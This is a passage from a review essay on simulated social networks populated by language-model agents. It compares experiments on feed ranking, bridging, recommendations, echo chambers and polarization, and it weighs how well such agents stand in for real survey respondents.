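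| Bridging | The outside posts are ones that a classifier scores highly for qualities such as empathy or reasoning | E–I index of −0.74; weaker link between partisanship and attention; attention less equal |
| Hidden statistics | Agents no longer see figures such as follower counts | Slightly more reposting and following; almost no change in the network's structure |
| Hidden biographies | Agents decide whether to follow without seeing the author's biography | Almost no change in the network's structure |

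Chronological order produced the most puzzling result, although its more even spread of attention is easy to explain. A chronological feed shows each post only briefly before newer ones replace it, so an early lead in reposts matters much less.

But why would the link between partisanship and attention grow stronger? Part of the answer may be statistical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's follower count depends on its partisanship and on luck, and that luck contributes nine times as much spread as partisanship. Halving the luck has this effect on the correlation:

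1 / √(1² + 9²) ≈ 0.11

1 / √(1² + 4.5²) ≈ 0.22

The correlation doubles, although partisans have gained no followers. They only stand out more because less luck hides the small advantage they already had.

Strong partisans may also have actually gained followers under the chronological feed. Posts with many reposts have appealed to many agents, some of whom are probably moderate. A feed of the newest posts has no such filter, and agents with strongly partisan personas may pick out whatever provokes them. A correlation can't separate the two explanations, but comparing the average number of followers that strong partisans and moderates have under each feed would. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) reported that chronological order "floated extreme content to the top". That goes beyond the evidence, since a chronological feed puts the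 newest posts at the top and the correlation started from about 0.1.

Bridging raised the share of cross-party ties from 8 to 13 percent. The gain was small partly because bridging selected only five of the ten posts in the feed. The other five still came from accounts the agent followed, which mostly belonged to its own party. If the posts bridging selected came equally from both parties, and one in ten posts from followed accounts came from an opponent, about 30 percent of the feed would come from the other party. With only 13 percent of ties crossing party lines, agents would then be passing over many of the opponents they saw.

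If agents mainly used biographies to screen out opponents, hiding the biographies should have produced more cross-party ties, but it hardly did. The sorting probably happens earlier, when an agent decides what to repost, or else the post itself reveals the author's party. Showing agents their opponents' posts does very little to create cross-party ties if the agents won't repost them. Michailidis and colleagues later reran the out-partisan boost with GPT-4o-mini and found virtually no cross-party ties when agents had their full personas.

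Bridging also made attention less equal. A post's score depends on its text, so a few high-scoring posts could occupy the outside half of everyone's feed. Larooij and Törnberg describe this as a trade-off between content quality and the diversity of people whose posts get seen. A designer could limit the inequality by capping how often a post appears, or by choosing at random among all posts above a certain score.

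### Whether the platform needed an algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg conclude more broadly that the faults of social media "may be rooted" in platform architecture, by which they mean the cycle in which reposts bring new followers and those followers determine what spreads next. On this view, ranking is a minor cause, and a better feed can help only to a limited extent.

Several news reports emphasized that these problems arose without a recommendation algorithm. Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* reported that the agents sorted themselves into echo chambers "even without the invisible hand of the algorithm". ZME Science wrote that the platform had "no recommendation algorithms", and PPC Land attributed the problems to basic architecture "rather than algorithmic manipulation". Tangermann wrote that social media platforms "may be doomed" to stay polarized,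 and misidentified the model as GPT-4o when it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The Week's *What an all-bot social network tells us about social media* stayed closer to the results, describing them as "far from encouraging" and explaining that bridging had mixed effects.

Larooij and Törnberg themselves write that the problems arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization", so the press is not to blame for the claim about algorithms. But their baseline filled half of every feed with highly reposted posts from strangers, which is both a recommendation policy and a simple form of engagement ranking. They may have meant, correctly, that the platform had no personalized system like those that large companies train on users' behaviour. Even so, a popularity rule is enough to create the rich-get-richer pattern that critics of engagement ranking have in mind.

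The chronological condition is closer to what the press thought the study had tested, and its results differ for each problem. Attention became more equal without the popularity rule, so the rule caused a good part of the inequality. Segregation persisted, which suggests that it didn't depend on the rule. The link between partisanship and attention grew stronger, so engagement ranking can't have been its only source.

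Michailidis and colleagues' chronological feed is an even cleaner test of segregation because it has neither a popularity rule nor places reserved for followed accounts. They report consistent results for this feed and the out-partisan boost, and for all four of their models, including the newer gpt-5.4-mini. Agents with full personas seem to segregate even without a ranking algorithm.

These experiments don't establish that the architecture causes the problems. The researchers changed the feed and the visible cues, and the problems mostly remained, which points to the repost-and-follow cycle only by elimination. All six interventions left that cycle in place, but they also left the agents unchanged, and Michailidis and colleagues have since found that the wording of the personas drives the segregation on this same platform. They recommend testing claims about architecture by varying the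 architecture and keeping the personas fixed. A researcher could do that here by letting agents follow authors without reposting them first, or by removing reposting altogether.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) reports a similar experiment in a network model with rule-based agents, where turning reposting on or off greatly changed how echo chambers formed. This supports Larooij and Törnberg's argument about reposting and suggests that removing reposts would be a worthwhile seventh intervention. However, agents that follow numerical rules may respond quite differently from agents that read posts.

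Older models also show that a segregated network is weak evidence for any one cause, so a simulation that reproduces one does not establish how it arose on real platforms. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes models in which echo chambers emerge from individual biases alone, with no technological filter. In other models, they form on a network that never changes, provided it is already divided into clusters. At least one model produces them without individual bias or a preference for similar people.

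Some evidence suggests that the feed does matter. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a mathematical model to Italian Twitter debates from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what users see and how they respond. They compared a chronological feed with two attempts to change behaviour, warning people about misinformation before they meet it and prompting them to think about accuracy. All three reduced engagement, but the chronological feed did more to change the structure of the debate. They also designed a recommender that increased engagement and diversity while reducing segregation, though with only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains. The study doesn't refute the architectural argument, because it didn't test the repost-and-follow cycle, but it does undermine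 the idea that changes to the feed are bound to be superficial. Its model also has an advantage over Larooij and Törnberg's platform because it was fitted to records of real users.

Larooij and Törnberg anticipate several of these objections. They deliberately kept the model minimal and call their findings a starting point for further inquiry, which is a good defence of the experiment. A minimal model can show that posting, reposting and following are enough to produce segregation among these agents, but not that the same process segregates people or that nothing else contributes.

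They also describe the interventions as upper bounds, more extreme than anything a real platform would plausibly adopt. If even an extreme change does little, a moderate one should do less. But the changes to the feed were limited in one respect, because they left out the five posts from followed accounts, which a real platform could also rerank. Applying a bridging rule to all ten posts might have moved the E–I index well beyond −0.74, so that figure can't be called a limit without testing that condition.

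They repeated the experiment with two other language models and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the results are a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but it doesn't rule out an exaggeration that all the models share. Törnberg told Ars Technica that using AI agents brings "all kind of biases and limitations".

### Two rules called bridging

The two bridging experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

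| | Törnberg and colleagues (2023) | Larooij and Törnberg (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| What the rule favours | Posts with likes from the party opposed to the author's | Posts whose text a classifier scores highly |
| Part of the feed it controls | All of it | Five posts out of ten |
| Follower network | Fixed, with 30 accounts followed by each agent | Grows during the run |
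| What the E–I index counts | Comments and likes | Follower ties |
| E–I index without bridging | −0.70 for comments, −0.78 for likes | −0.84 |
| E–I index with bridging | +0.33 for comments, −0.18 for likes | −0.74 |

The rules can easily rank the same post differently. Suppose a Democrat writes a patient, well-reasoned argument for stricter gun laws. A classifier that scores posts for reasoning and empathy will probably rate it highly even if no Republican likes it, because the classifier rewards a way of writing that designers hope will appeal to both parties. Suppose another Democrat writes a one-line joke about a terrible referee, and 20 Republicans like it. The joke has little reasoning or empathy for the classifier to reward, but it goes to the top of a feed ranked by cross-party likes, which favors posts that have already appealed to the other party.

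Each rule has practical weaknesses. A new post has no likes, so a platform that ranks only by cross-party likes must first use another method to show it to some opponents. A classifier can score the post immediately, but it may favour people who write in the approved style. Its score also doesn't measure how the other party will react, which is a serious gap if the aim is to change who follows whom.

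The experiments differ as much in the outcomes they measure as in their ranking rules. Comments change as soon as the feed does, because an agent can comment only on what it sees. To form a follower tie, an agent must also repost something and decide to follow its author. Ties accumulate, so the final count includes those formed early in the run. Comments can also be hostile. An agent that replies "You people never learn" to an opponent raises the cross-party share of comments but is unlikely to follow that opponent afterwards.

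The change from −0.70 to +0.33 and the change from −0.84 to −0.74 don't contradict each other, because they are changes in different measures. It is still unknown how much of the gap comes from the ranking rule and how much from the growing network. To find out, researchers would need to run both rules on both kinds of network, with the same model, personas and share of the feed, and count comments and ties in every condition. I would guess that ranking by likes outperforms ranking by the classifier on both networks, because it uses information about opponents' reactions, but that the gain in ties stays far below the gain in comments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) has since put bridging content in the feeds of real users, and the practical question will be settled there.

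### Position in the feed and position in the prompt

The 2023 and 2025 experiments mainly changed which posts agents saw. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* tests the effect of rank more directly. The researchers assigned 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents to five conditions and gave them feeds of 40 real tweets. In one condition, two news posts replaced two randomly chosen tweets. In another, the same posts appeared in the first and third positions, so comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of position.

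Agents engaged with news (by liking, commenting on or reposting it, or following its source) 0.027 times per step with an unmodified feed, 0.227 times with two added news posts, and 1.618 times when those two posts were near the top. Moving the same posts up multiplied engagement by about seven. Adding four news posts without moving them up produced 0.363 actions per step, and making two posts appear to come from celebrities produced 0.347.

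The language model receives all 40 tweets as one long text, so a post's position in the feed is also its position in the prompt, and language models don't give equal weight to every part of a long input. In the unmodified feed, 70 percent of all engagement went to the first three posts, and a post in first place attracted the same engagement whether or not it was news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but that is because they scroll and stop. The researchers warn against relying on the measured size of the effect and suggest separating feed rank from prompt order in future simulations. One way would be to list the posts in random order and label each with its place in the feed.

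Their comparison with real users doesn't resolve this. They checked the added-news conditions against a YouTube field experiment that increased the share of news in people's recommendations. For each percentage point of extra news in the feed, the news share of people's viewing rose by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the news share of agents' actions rose by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The similarity is encouraging, although watching a video and liking a tweet are different actions. Moving news to the top had the largest effect in the simulation, but the researchers couldn't check that result because they found no comparable human experiment.

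This problem could affect smaller feeds too. Larooij and Törnberg used the same model, and even among ten posts, the first might have an advantage unless the program shuffles them. A careful replication would record each chosen post's position in the prompt.

A limit on the number of actions an agent may take can also hide the effect of a feed. Sarangi and colleagues compared a chronological feed of followed accounts with two recommendation systems, using the same personas and showing ten posts per feed. The recommendation systems could increase engagement, but this effect was hidden when agents used up their allowed actions under every feed. Instructing agents to behave more realistically weakened the effect, and it was stronger with Qwen3.5-9B than with the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Larooij and Törnberg's agents reposted or posted on almost every turn of the baseline. In a simulation like theirs,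 a better feed can barely raise total activity, so its effects can appear only in what agents share and whom they follow.

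## Simulation experiments that change whom or what is recommended

Besides ranking posts, a platform can suggest accounts to follow. In the most direct comparison so far, suggesting accounts and recommending single posts had similar effects on how divided a network became. Suggested accounts might have been expected to divide it more, because an accepted suggestion affects every later post.

### Suggested connections and recommended posts

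Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues built networks of 100 agents, with an average of five connections each, and had them discuss remote work for 200 steps. They mostly used GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. At each step the program picks one agent, favouring the more active ones, and the model writes a post of one to three sentences that fits the agent's current stance. All the agent's neighbours then read the post.

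The researchers used two rules to decide which agents to bring together. One compares neighbours:

similarity = neighbours the two agents share / all neighbours of either agent

If Ana is connected to Ben, Cem and Dia, and Eli is connected to Cem, Dia, Finn and Gus, they share two of their five distinct neighbours and score 0.4. "People you may know" suggestions based on mutual friends work in much the same way.

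The other rule also takes opinions into account. The program starts a random walk at one agent, moves repeatedly from neighbour to neighbour, and has a 15 percent chance of returning to the start at each step. Agents that the walk visits often get high scores. The walk prefers steps between agents who agree:

weight of a step = 1 − (gap between the two opinions) / 2

For an agent at +0.6, a neighbour at +0.8 has a weight of 0.9 and a neighbour at −0.6 has a weight of 0.4, so the walk moves to the like-minded neighbour 69 percent of the time.

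Each rule ran in two versions. In one, the program added the 200 highest-scoring connections before the discussion began. In the other, it left the network unchanged and showed each post to four extra agents, chosen at random with probabilities based on their scores. In both versions, a post reached about nine agents instead of five.

The model updates a reader's opinion in a single step. It receives the post, the reader's stance in words (such as "leaning in favor"), one of five descriptions of stubbornness, and a note on whether the reader is connected to the author. It then outputs one of the eleven stances. According to the prompt, one post usually changes little, but an agreeable post can strengthen a view, a convincing one can shift it, and a hostile one can provoke resistance.

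Besides opinion variance and the average distance from neutral, the researchers counted reinforcing interactions, in which the author and reader are on the same side and the reader becomes more extreme.

Without recommendations, opinion variance ended at 0.64. All four kinds of recommendation raised it, by 0.05 (connections based on shared neighbours) to 0.12 (posts chosen by the opinion-weighted walk). These differences were statistically significant over ten paired runs. But recommendation also gave agents nearly twice as much to read, so in a second comparison the researchers stopped each run once it reached the baseline's total number of exposures, after about 113 steps.

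| Condition | Distance from neutral, full run | Distance from neutral, equal exposures | Opinion variance, equal exposures | Reinforcing interactions, equal exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 89 |
| New connections, shared neighbours | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 116 |
| New connections, opinion-weighted walk | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 128 |
| Single posts, shared neighbours | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 97 |
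| Single posts, opinion-weighted walk | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 105 |

With equal exposure, the increases in variance shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, so some of the effect came from agents reading more, regardless of who wrote what they read. New connections still produced more reinforcing interactions than single posts did, which makes sense because a connection brings the same pair of agents together repeatedly.

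Most of the polarization came from ordinary conversation between neighbours, not from recommendation. The method for drawing the starting opinions implies an initial variance of roughly 0.15, so conversation added about 0.5 and recommendation at most 0.12. The most likely cause is the update step. In a separate test of three language models, simulated readers moved further towards their own side after 27 to 40 percent of posts from the opposite side. They also became more extreme after about a fifth of posts that were on their own side but milder than their own view. Unlike agents in the oldest opinion models, these readers don't simply average the opinions they encounter.

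The tone of a post mattered too. The researchers took a friendly post in favour of remote work and added a sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. Among readers who opposed remote work, the average shift towards the author fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

The main pattern generally held for other topics, another type of network, and a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although the size of the effect varied. More recommendations usually made opinions diverge faster, but very large numbers sometimes led to less final polarization than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought more opponents together.

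The simulation leaves out much of what could make a lasting connection different from a single post. Agents remember only their current stance. They can't reshare posts, so a new connection can't carry material from further away. They also accept every suggested connection, whereas agents on Larooij and Törnberg's platform passed over most opponents. The similar results for connections and posts may therefore not hold in a simulation with memory and resharing.

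Both rules tend to select like-minded agents, the first because agents in the same part of the network started with similar opinions. Without a comparison with randomly chosen strangers, it's hard to say how much of the remaining effect comes from similarity.

### Similar, opposing and random exposure

A reproduction of an earlier echo-chamber study includes that missing comparison. The original study, *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), placed 50 GPT-4o-mini agents on a fixed network and simulated 30 days of discussion on subjects such as euthanasia. Each agent has a short-term memory for the current day and a summary of earlier days. Every evening it reconsiders its belief, which is scored from −2 to +2.

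The recommendation policy shows agents only those neighbours whose beliefs are at most two points from their own. An agent at 0 can therefore hear neighbours with any belief, but an agent at +2 can hear only those at 0, +1 and +2, so the policy shields the most extreme agents from the other side.

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of network. In a small-world network, most connections are within close groups and a few link different groups. A scale-free network has a few hubs with many connections, and a random network is built with neither feature. They tracked opinion variance, disagreement between neighbours, and the correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours' average belief. In 2026, Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in their own software, with the same model and five runs per condition.

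| Network | Change in variance, original / reproduction | Change in neighbour disagreement, original / reproduction | Change in neighbour correlation, original / reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.58 / +0.52 | −0.19 / +0.02 | +0.40 / +0.30 |
| Scale-free | +0.58 / +0.59 | −0.47 / −0.36 | +0.67 / +0.58 |
| Random | +0.94 / +0.46 | +0.16 / +0.05 | +0.49 / +0.35 |

The results for the scale-free network reproduced well. In the small-world network, disagreement did not fall as it had in the original study, which weakens the claim that this network also produces echo chambers. The original study's largest rise in variance, on the random network, was half as large in the reproduction. Sarangi and colleagues also ran the original code and found similar departures from the published numbers, so rebuilding the software is probably not the main cause of the differences.

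Wang and colleagues take the rise in variance as a sign that language-model agents are more realistic than two numerical opinion models, in which variance mostly fell or barely changed. This is weak evidence, because they didn't compare either kind of model with the opinions of a real group over time. A numerical model could also produce more polarization if its agents were made to move away from views they dislike.

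The more informative part of the reproduction varies only which neighbours an agent hears from on the scale-free network. The reported changes imply a starting variance of about 2.13.

| Neighbours shown | Final variance | Change from the start | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar beliefs | 2.72 | +0.59 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | +0.30 | 0.45 |
| Opposing beliefs | 1.80 | −0.34 | 0.41 |

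About half of the increase in polarization remained when neighbours appeared at random. The preference for similar beliefs accounts for the other half, and showing agents their opponents reversed the trend. These results are stronger evidence that it matters whom agents see than the comparison between recommendation and no recommendation, because the network, the model and the agents stayed the same.

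Neighbour correlation hardly differed between the three policies. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that groups may have shifted internally without mixing. A simple explanation is that the network is fixed and all three policies choose among an agent's existing neighbours, who therefore remain its only source of influence. A recommender may thus make a population less extreme without making it less clustered. For example, two groups of neighbours can move from +2 and −2 to +1 and −1, which greatly reduces the variance but leaves the correlation between neighbours unchanged.

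Sarangi and colleagues then let the agents post, reply, repost and like, as on Twitter, instead of showing them one another's opinions directly. The echo chamber persisted, with a variance of 2.99 and a neighbour correlation of 0.41. When the researchers stopped reminding agents of their previous belief, these figures fell to 2.70 and 0.30, and beliefs changed more than twice as much from step to step. Simpler memory weakened the pattern further. With Qwen3.5-4B in place of GPT-4o-mini, opinions still spread out but neighbours no longer resembled one another (the correlation was −0.11), so the echo chamber in the original sense of like-minded neighbours in opposing camps depended on the model.

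It would also be premature to recommend showing real users more of their opponents. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues cite experimental evidence that exposure to opposing political views can increase people's polarization in some settings. Simulation results are mixed too. Agents in one simulation became more moderate when they met opponents, but those in the remote-work discussion often moved away from their opponents.

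All these agents talked within a network that stayed fixed once the discussion began. In *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had agents change their connections as well as their opinions, and used Twitter data as a benchmark. The two kinds of change can then reinforce each other, because an agent that has moved to one side can drop the neighbours who might have moved it back.

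Wang and colleagues also tested two remedies on the scale-free network. In one, agents who had expressed an extreme view saw an argument from the opposite side. In the other, they saw general messages such as "Issues are rarely black and white". Both remedies reduced extreme opinions and the correlation between neighbours. The result for the general messages needs particular caution, because a model trained to follow instructions may treat a reminder to keep an open mind as an instruction, while a person scrolling past it might ignore it.

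### Why some simulations end in agreement

An earlier study, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found nearly the opposite of an echo chamber. It used a group of ten GPT-3.5 agents with no recommendation policy. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random, one to write a tweet and the other to read it and report an opinion. Each of the 15 topics had a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. The agents' initial opinions were spread evenly from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2).

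When the statement was false, the agents' average opinion ended at −1.33, and the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 1.49 to 0.60. When the statement was true, the average rose to only +0.52, so the agents rejected false statements more readily than they accepted true ones. Even when all ten agents strongly believed at first that global warming was a hoax, their average opinion ended at −1.3.

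Much of the agents' agreement didn't require persuasion. When Chuang and colleagues repeatedly asked agents for their opinions without letting them communicate, the answers still drifted towards the truth. The model's own knowledge and training were pulling agents away from their assigned beliefs.

The researchers could prevent this by adding a sentence to the prompt that described confirmation bias, the tendency to accept only what supports one's existing view. With the strong version, the final spread for true statements was 1.52, almost exactly what the agents started with. Chuang and colleagues call this fragmentation, but the instruction seems to have preserved differences of opinion more than it widened them.

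The designs differ in several ways that help explain the opposite outcomes.

| | Chuang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Mainly GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini |
| Topic | Statements with a known answer | An ethical question, such as euthanasia | Remote work and other everyday choices |
| Whom agents hear | Anyone, at random | Neighbours, filtered by belief | Neighbours, with or without recommendations |
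| Help in keeping a view | None, unless the prompt adds confirmation bias | A reminder of the agent's current belief | Current stance, stubbornness and a description of possible reactions |
| Spread of opinions | Falls | Rises | Rises |

A language-model agent has no fixed rule for changing its opinion. On a factual question, the model strongly favours one answer, and agents on the wrong side tend to drift towards it whatever their neighbours write. The persona and the conversation have more influence on a question with no comparable correct answer, such as whether remote work is a good idea. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a topic that left room for different opinions. That choice is reasonable for studying polarization, but it excludes the topics on which agents would be least likely to polarize.

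An agent's opinions also depend on its instructions and the choice of neighbours. Reminding an agent of its stance makes that stance harder to abandon, and hiding opponents removes one reason to abandon it. Researchers can get consensus or polarization from the same general method by changing these settings, so neither outcome alone is much evidence about people. Differences between recommendation policies are more useful if they hold across several topics and models. Chuang and colleagues' no-interaction control would also be valuable in polarization studies because it measures how far opinions move when agents don't interact.

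### OASIS and the effect of scale

Fifty or a hundred agents is a small number for studying a recommender that searches a large platform for interesting content. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OASIS*, a simulator for up to a million agents with separate recommendation systems for X and Reddit, and ran it with the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Agents on the simulated X receive posts from accounts they follow, ranked by likes, and posts from strangers. To choose the latter, the program looks for posts whose embeddings resemble that of the user's profile and recent activity. It also favours recent posts and authors with many followers. On the simulated Reddit, every post has a "hot score" based on Reddit's published formula. For a post with more likes than dislikes, it amounts to this:

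hot score = log₁₀(likes − dislikes) + submission time in seconds / 45,000

The logarithm makes early votes count most. Going from 1 net like to 10 adds one point, and adding another point takes 90 more. A post also scores one point higher than a post made 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) earlier with the same net likes. A post with 10 net likes therefore ranks level with one that has 100 but is 12.5 hours older.

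Yang and colleagues compared the simulated X with 198 real cascades, records of how a post spread from user to user, each involving 100 to 700 people. The researchers gave the agents the real users' profiles, connections, earlier posts and usual hours of activity, then released the original post. They measured how many users it reached, how many were at the widest level of the cascade, and how many steps it travelled from its source. The average error was about 30 percent of the normalized scale.

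OASIS reproduced the width of cascades and the number of users in them fairly well, but its cascades were too shallow. Too many agents reposted from near the source, and too few passed the post along a chain. The researchers suspect that their recommender represents famous accounts well but misses the less prominent users who carry a post from one group to another. This makes OASIS less useful for studying recommendations to strangers, which are often how a post gets from one group to the next.

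Two of the component tests support the design. Posts spread much less without the recommender, and the simulated cascades matched real ones less closely when users were constantly active instead of following their real hours. Realistic activity hours may matter as much as a well-designed recommendation rule, because a post is unlikely to spread while the users who would like it are inactive.

To study polarization, Yang and colleagues asked 196 agents whether a novelist should risk writing a great book or continue with safe, ordinary ones. The agents began with cautious views, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged their advice increasingly cautious over 80 steps when comparing it with the original. The shift was stronger with a version of Llama that had its safety training removed.

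Psychologists call this group polarization, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme together. It differs from a population splitting into two camps because opinion variance need not rise. The experiment supports the idea that discussion among like-minded agents makes them more extreme, but it doesn't isolate the recommender's contribution because it has no comparison run in which the agents hold the same discussion with random posts.

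The herding experiment can be compared directly with an earlier one on people, in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly varied the first vote on comments on a real website. Yang and colleagues used 116,932 Reddit comments and 3,600 agents, giving some comments an initial like, some an initial dislike and some neither. Agents responded to a first like much as people had. After a first dislike, people tended to correct the score upwards, whereas agents added dislikes or withheld likes.

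That difference matters for any recommender that uses votes. On a simulated Reddit, one early dislike can lower a post's position, so that fewer agents see it, and make those who do see it more likely to dislike it. On the human site, readers partly offset the early dislike. A simulation could therefore overstate how much a ranking formula harms posts that happen to get a dislike early on.

Larger populations changed some results. A herd effect on false posts appeared with 10,000 agents but not with 100, and the 196 core agents gave the novelist more varied advice when thousands of other agents joined the discussion. Most recommendation experiments use small populations, so they might miss effects that occur on large platforms.

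About 55 percent of the ordinary agents in OASIS's million-agent run never acted. Each had a 1 percent chance of acting at each of 60 time steps, so they acted 0.6 times on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OASIS doesn't keep all agents active or call the language model for every action. The run still took up to a week on 24 high-end processors. Agents wrote more posts related to four false news stories than to four true ones, but with only four pairs, the stories' wording or subject could easily explain the difference.

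### Films, products and narrowing recommendations

Other researchers simulate shops and streaming services, mainly to study whether recommendations narrow what people see. Rating data gives them a good starting point. *Agent4Rec*, the simulator in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023), has 1,000 agents for each type of service, built from real datasets. Each agent has a profile describing its tastes, a memory of its past experiences, and an action module that chooses how it responds to each page of recommendations. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), the memory holds both facts and emotions, so an agent can remember watching a film and being bored by it.

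Researchers can change the recommendation algorithm while keeping the agents the same. They can also train the recommender on the agents' responses and see whether its suggestions improve. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) used its simulator, *RecAgent*, to show that this feedback loop can also have a less desirable result.

RecAgent's recommender uses matrix factorization, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts how well they match by multiplying the paired numbers and adding the products. A user with 0.9 and 0.1 and a film with 0.8 and 0.2 have a predicted match of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The program recommends five items at a time, records what agents choose and search for, and retrains the recommender after each round.

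An example with invented numbers shows how this can narrow recommendations. A viewer whose tastes don't change accepts 60 percent of the thrillers and 40 percent of the comedies she is offered. The service first shows her five of each, and she accepts three thrillers and two comedies. If it copies those proportions, the next ten films include six thrillers and four comedies, and on average she accepts 3.6 thrillers and 1.6 comedies. Thrillers now make up 69 percent of her choices, and 77 percent after another round.

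The RecAgent study measured variety with entropy, which is high when choices are spread evenly and zero when they are all of one kind. In the example, entropy falls from 1 for the even split to 0.78 for the 77 percent split. The study used this measure to examine the "information cocoon", in which people see only things that match their existing preferences. Intervening more often in the recommendations reduced the problem, as did giving agents more friends, and combining remedies worked better still. Friends may help because they give an agent reasons to look for something the recommender wouldn't have offered.

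These results are plausible, but studies need to measure narrowing recommendations and narrowing tastes separately. In the film example, the recommendations narrow but the tastes do not. To detect a change in taste, researchers could interrupt the loop, offer every agent the same varied list, and see whether those who had received narrow recommendations now choose differently. But an agent whose persona includes a love of thrillers may show little change even if a person would have tired of them.

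The loop also depends on agents choosing roughly as people do. Researchers can check this directly with rating data by building an agent from part of a person's history, hiding the remaining ratings, and asking the agent to pick out the films the person liked. A fair test would include films the person disliked, since an agent that accepts everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems that use agents, treats agreement with real behaviour as a critical part of simulator design. More recently, researchers have begun to train agents to match that behaviour.

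### Training the agents and the recommender

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) judged that a prompt alone wasn't enough to make an agent behave like a social media user, so in *PolicySim* they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the posts and actions of real Twitter users. They then showed it pairs of responses, one from the real user and one from the untrained model, and trained it to prefer the real user's.

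The trained agents matched real users' actions, such as posting or reposting, 65.6 percent of the time. The same model without this training matched 60.6 percent, and random choice matched 36.1 percent. Huang and colleagues report the five-point gain from training as 8.26 percent, which is relative to the untrained score. Larger models didn't necessarily do better, since the untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen matched only 50.6 percent.

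When these agents discussed anti-abortion legislation, opinions spread out over time, and they spread out more with a recommender that favoured familiar interests. That agrees with the remote-work experiment. The more unusual part of PolicySim is a recommender that learns from the agents' reactions. After it shows a post to an agent, it receives a reward that depends on three things:

reward = difference in stance × engagement × (1 − 4 × toxicity of the reply)

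The program sets the last factor to zero whenever it would be negative, so a reply with a toxicity score above 0.25 receives no reward. The recommender, a type of machine-learning algorithm called a "contextual bandit", mostly repeats choices that have produced high rewards but also tries some whose value is uncertain.

The method raised the share of interactions between agents with different stances from 4 to 56 percent and cut average toxicity from 0.056 to 0.039. A simpler learning method reached 50 percent but raised toxicity to 0.063. For a second goal, the researchers adjusted how widely each agent's posts spread and reduced the share of misinformed agents from 40 to 24 percent.

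More contact didn't bring opinions closer together. The standard deviation of stances went from 0.47 to 0.48, although Huang and colleagues describe it as reduced. The average stance rose from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1, so the agents became considerably more supportive of anti-abortion legislation. The reward doesn't include the direction of stances, and a platform using such a recommender to encourage conversation would probably not want it to move public opinion on abortion. Designers should measure such side effects alongside the goal they are optimizing.

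Training also steers a recommender toward whatever works on the simulated users, including anything that works only because they behave differently from people. If agents reply politely to opponents more often than people do, the recommender will learn to bring opponents together and will earn high rewards for it. A fixed policy might benefit from the same error, but only by chance. A learning recommender's success with the agents that trained it is therefore weaker evidence than success with agents built on another model, which would be easy to test before involving any people.

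*Unicoon*, which Chunyu Wei, Yongsiqi Tu and Yunhai Wang presented in 2026, brings the social and commercial lines of research closer together. According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, information travels through both users' connections and a recommender, and the connections change as agents interact. Researchers could use this design to test whether friends still widen what users see, as they did in RecAgent, when users can also choose new friends with tastes like their own.

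## Tests of simulated people against real people

Before the agents interact, researchers ask an agent and the person it imitates the same question and compare the answers. This is simpler than testing the agents together, because an odd result is hard to trace to any one agent when hundreds are reacting to one another's posts.

Tests that compare simulated people with real people use three standards. The first is whether the agents' answers match the average answer of a population. The second is whether they match the answers of its subgroups, including how much the members of each group disagree. The third is whether each agent's answers match those of the person its persona is based on.

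A simulation can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose that 60 of 100 Democrats and 40 of 100 Republicans want a platform to hide like counts.

| How the agents answer | Support overall | Support among Democrats | Support among Republicans | Agents that match their person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By drawing an answer with their party's real odds | 50% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
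| By giving their party's most common answer | 50% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

All three simulations match the average exactly. The third predicts individuals best because it gives everyone their party's majority answer, which is the best guess possible from party alone. But this also turns a modest difference between the parties into a complete split, so a researcher who chose a simulation by its accuracy on individuals would pick the worst of the three for studying polarization.

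### Averages and groups

Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced "silicon samples", groups of simulated survey respondents. They gave GPT-3 demographic descriptions of real respondents to US political surveys and reported that its answers closely matched those of the corresponding groups. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, were much more sceptical. They asked ChatGPT for feeling-thermometer ratings, which simulations also use to measure affective polarization. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the ratings varied too little and exaggerated partisanship.

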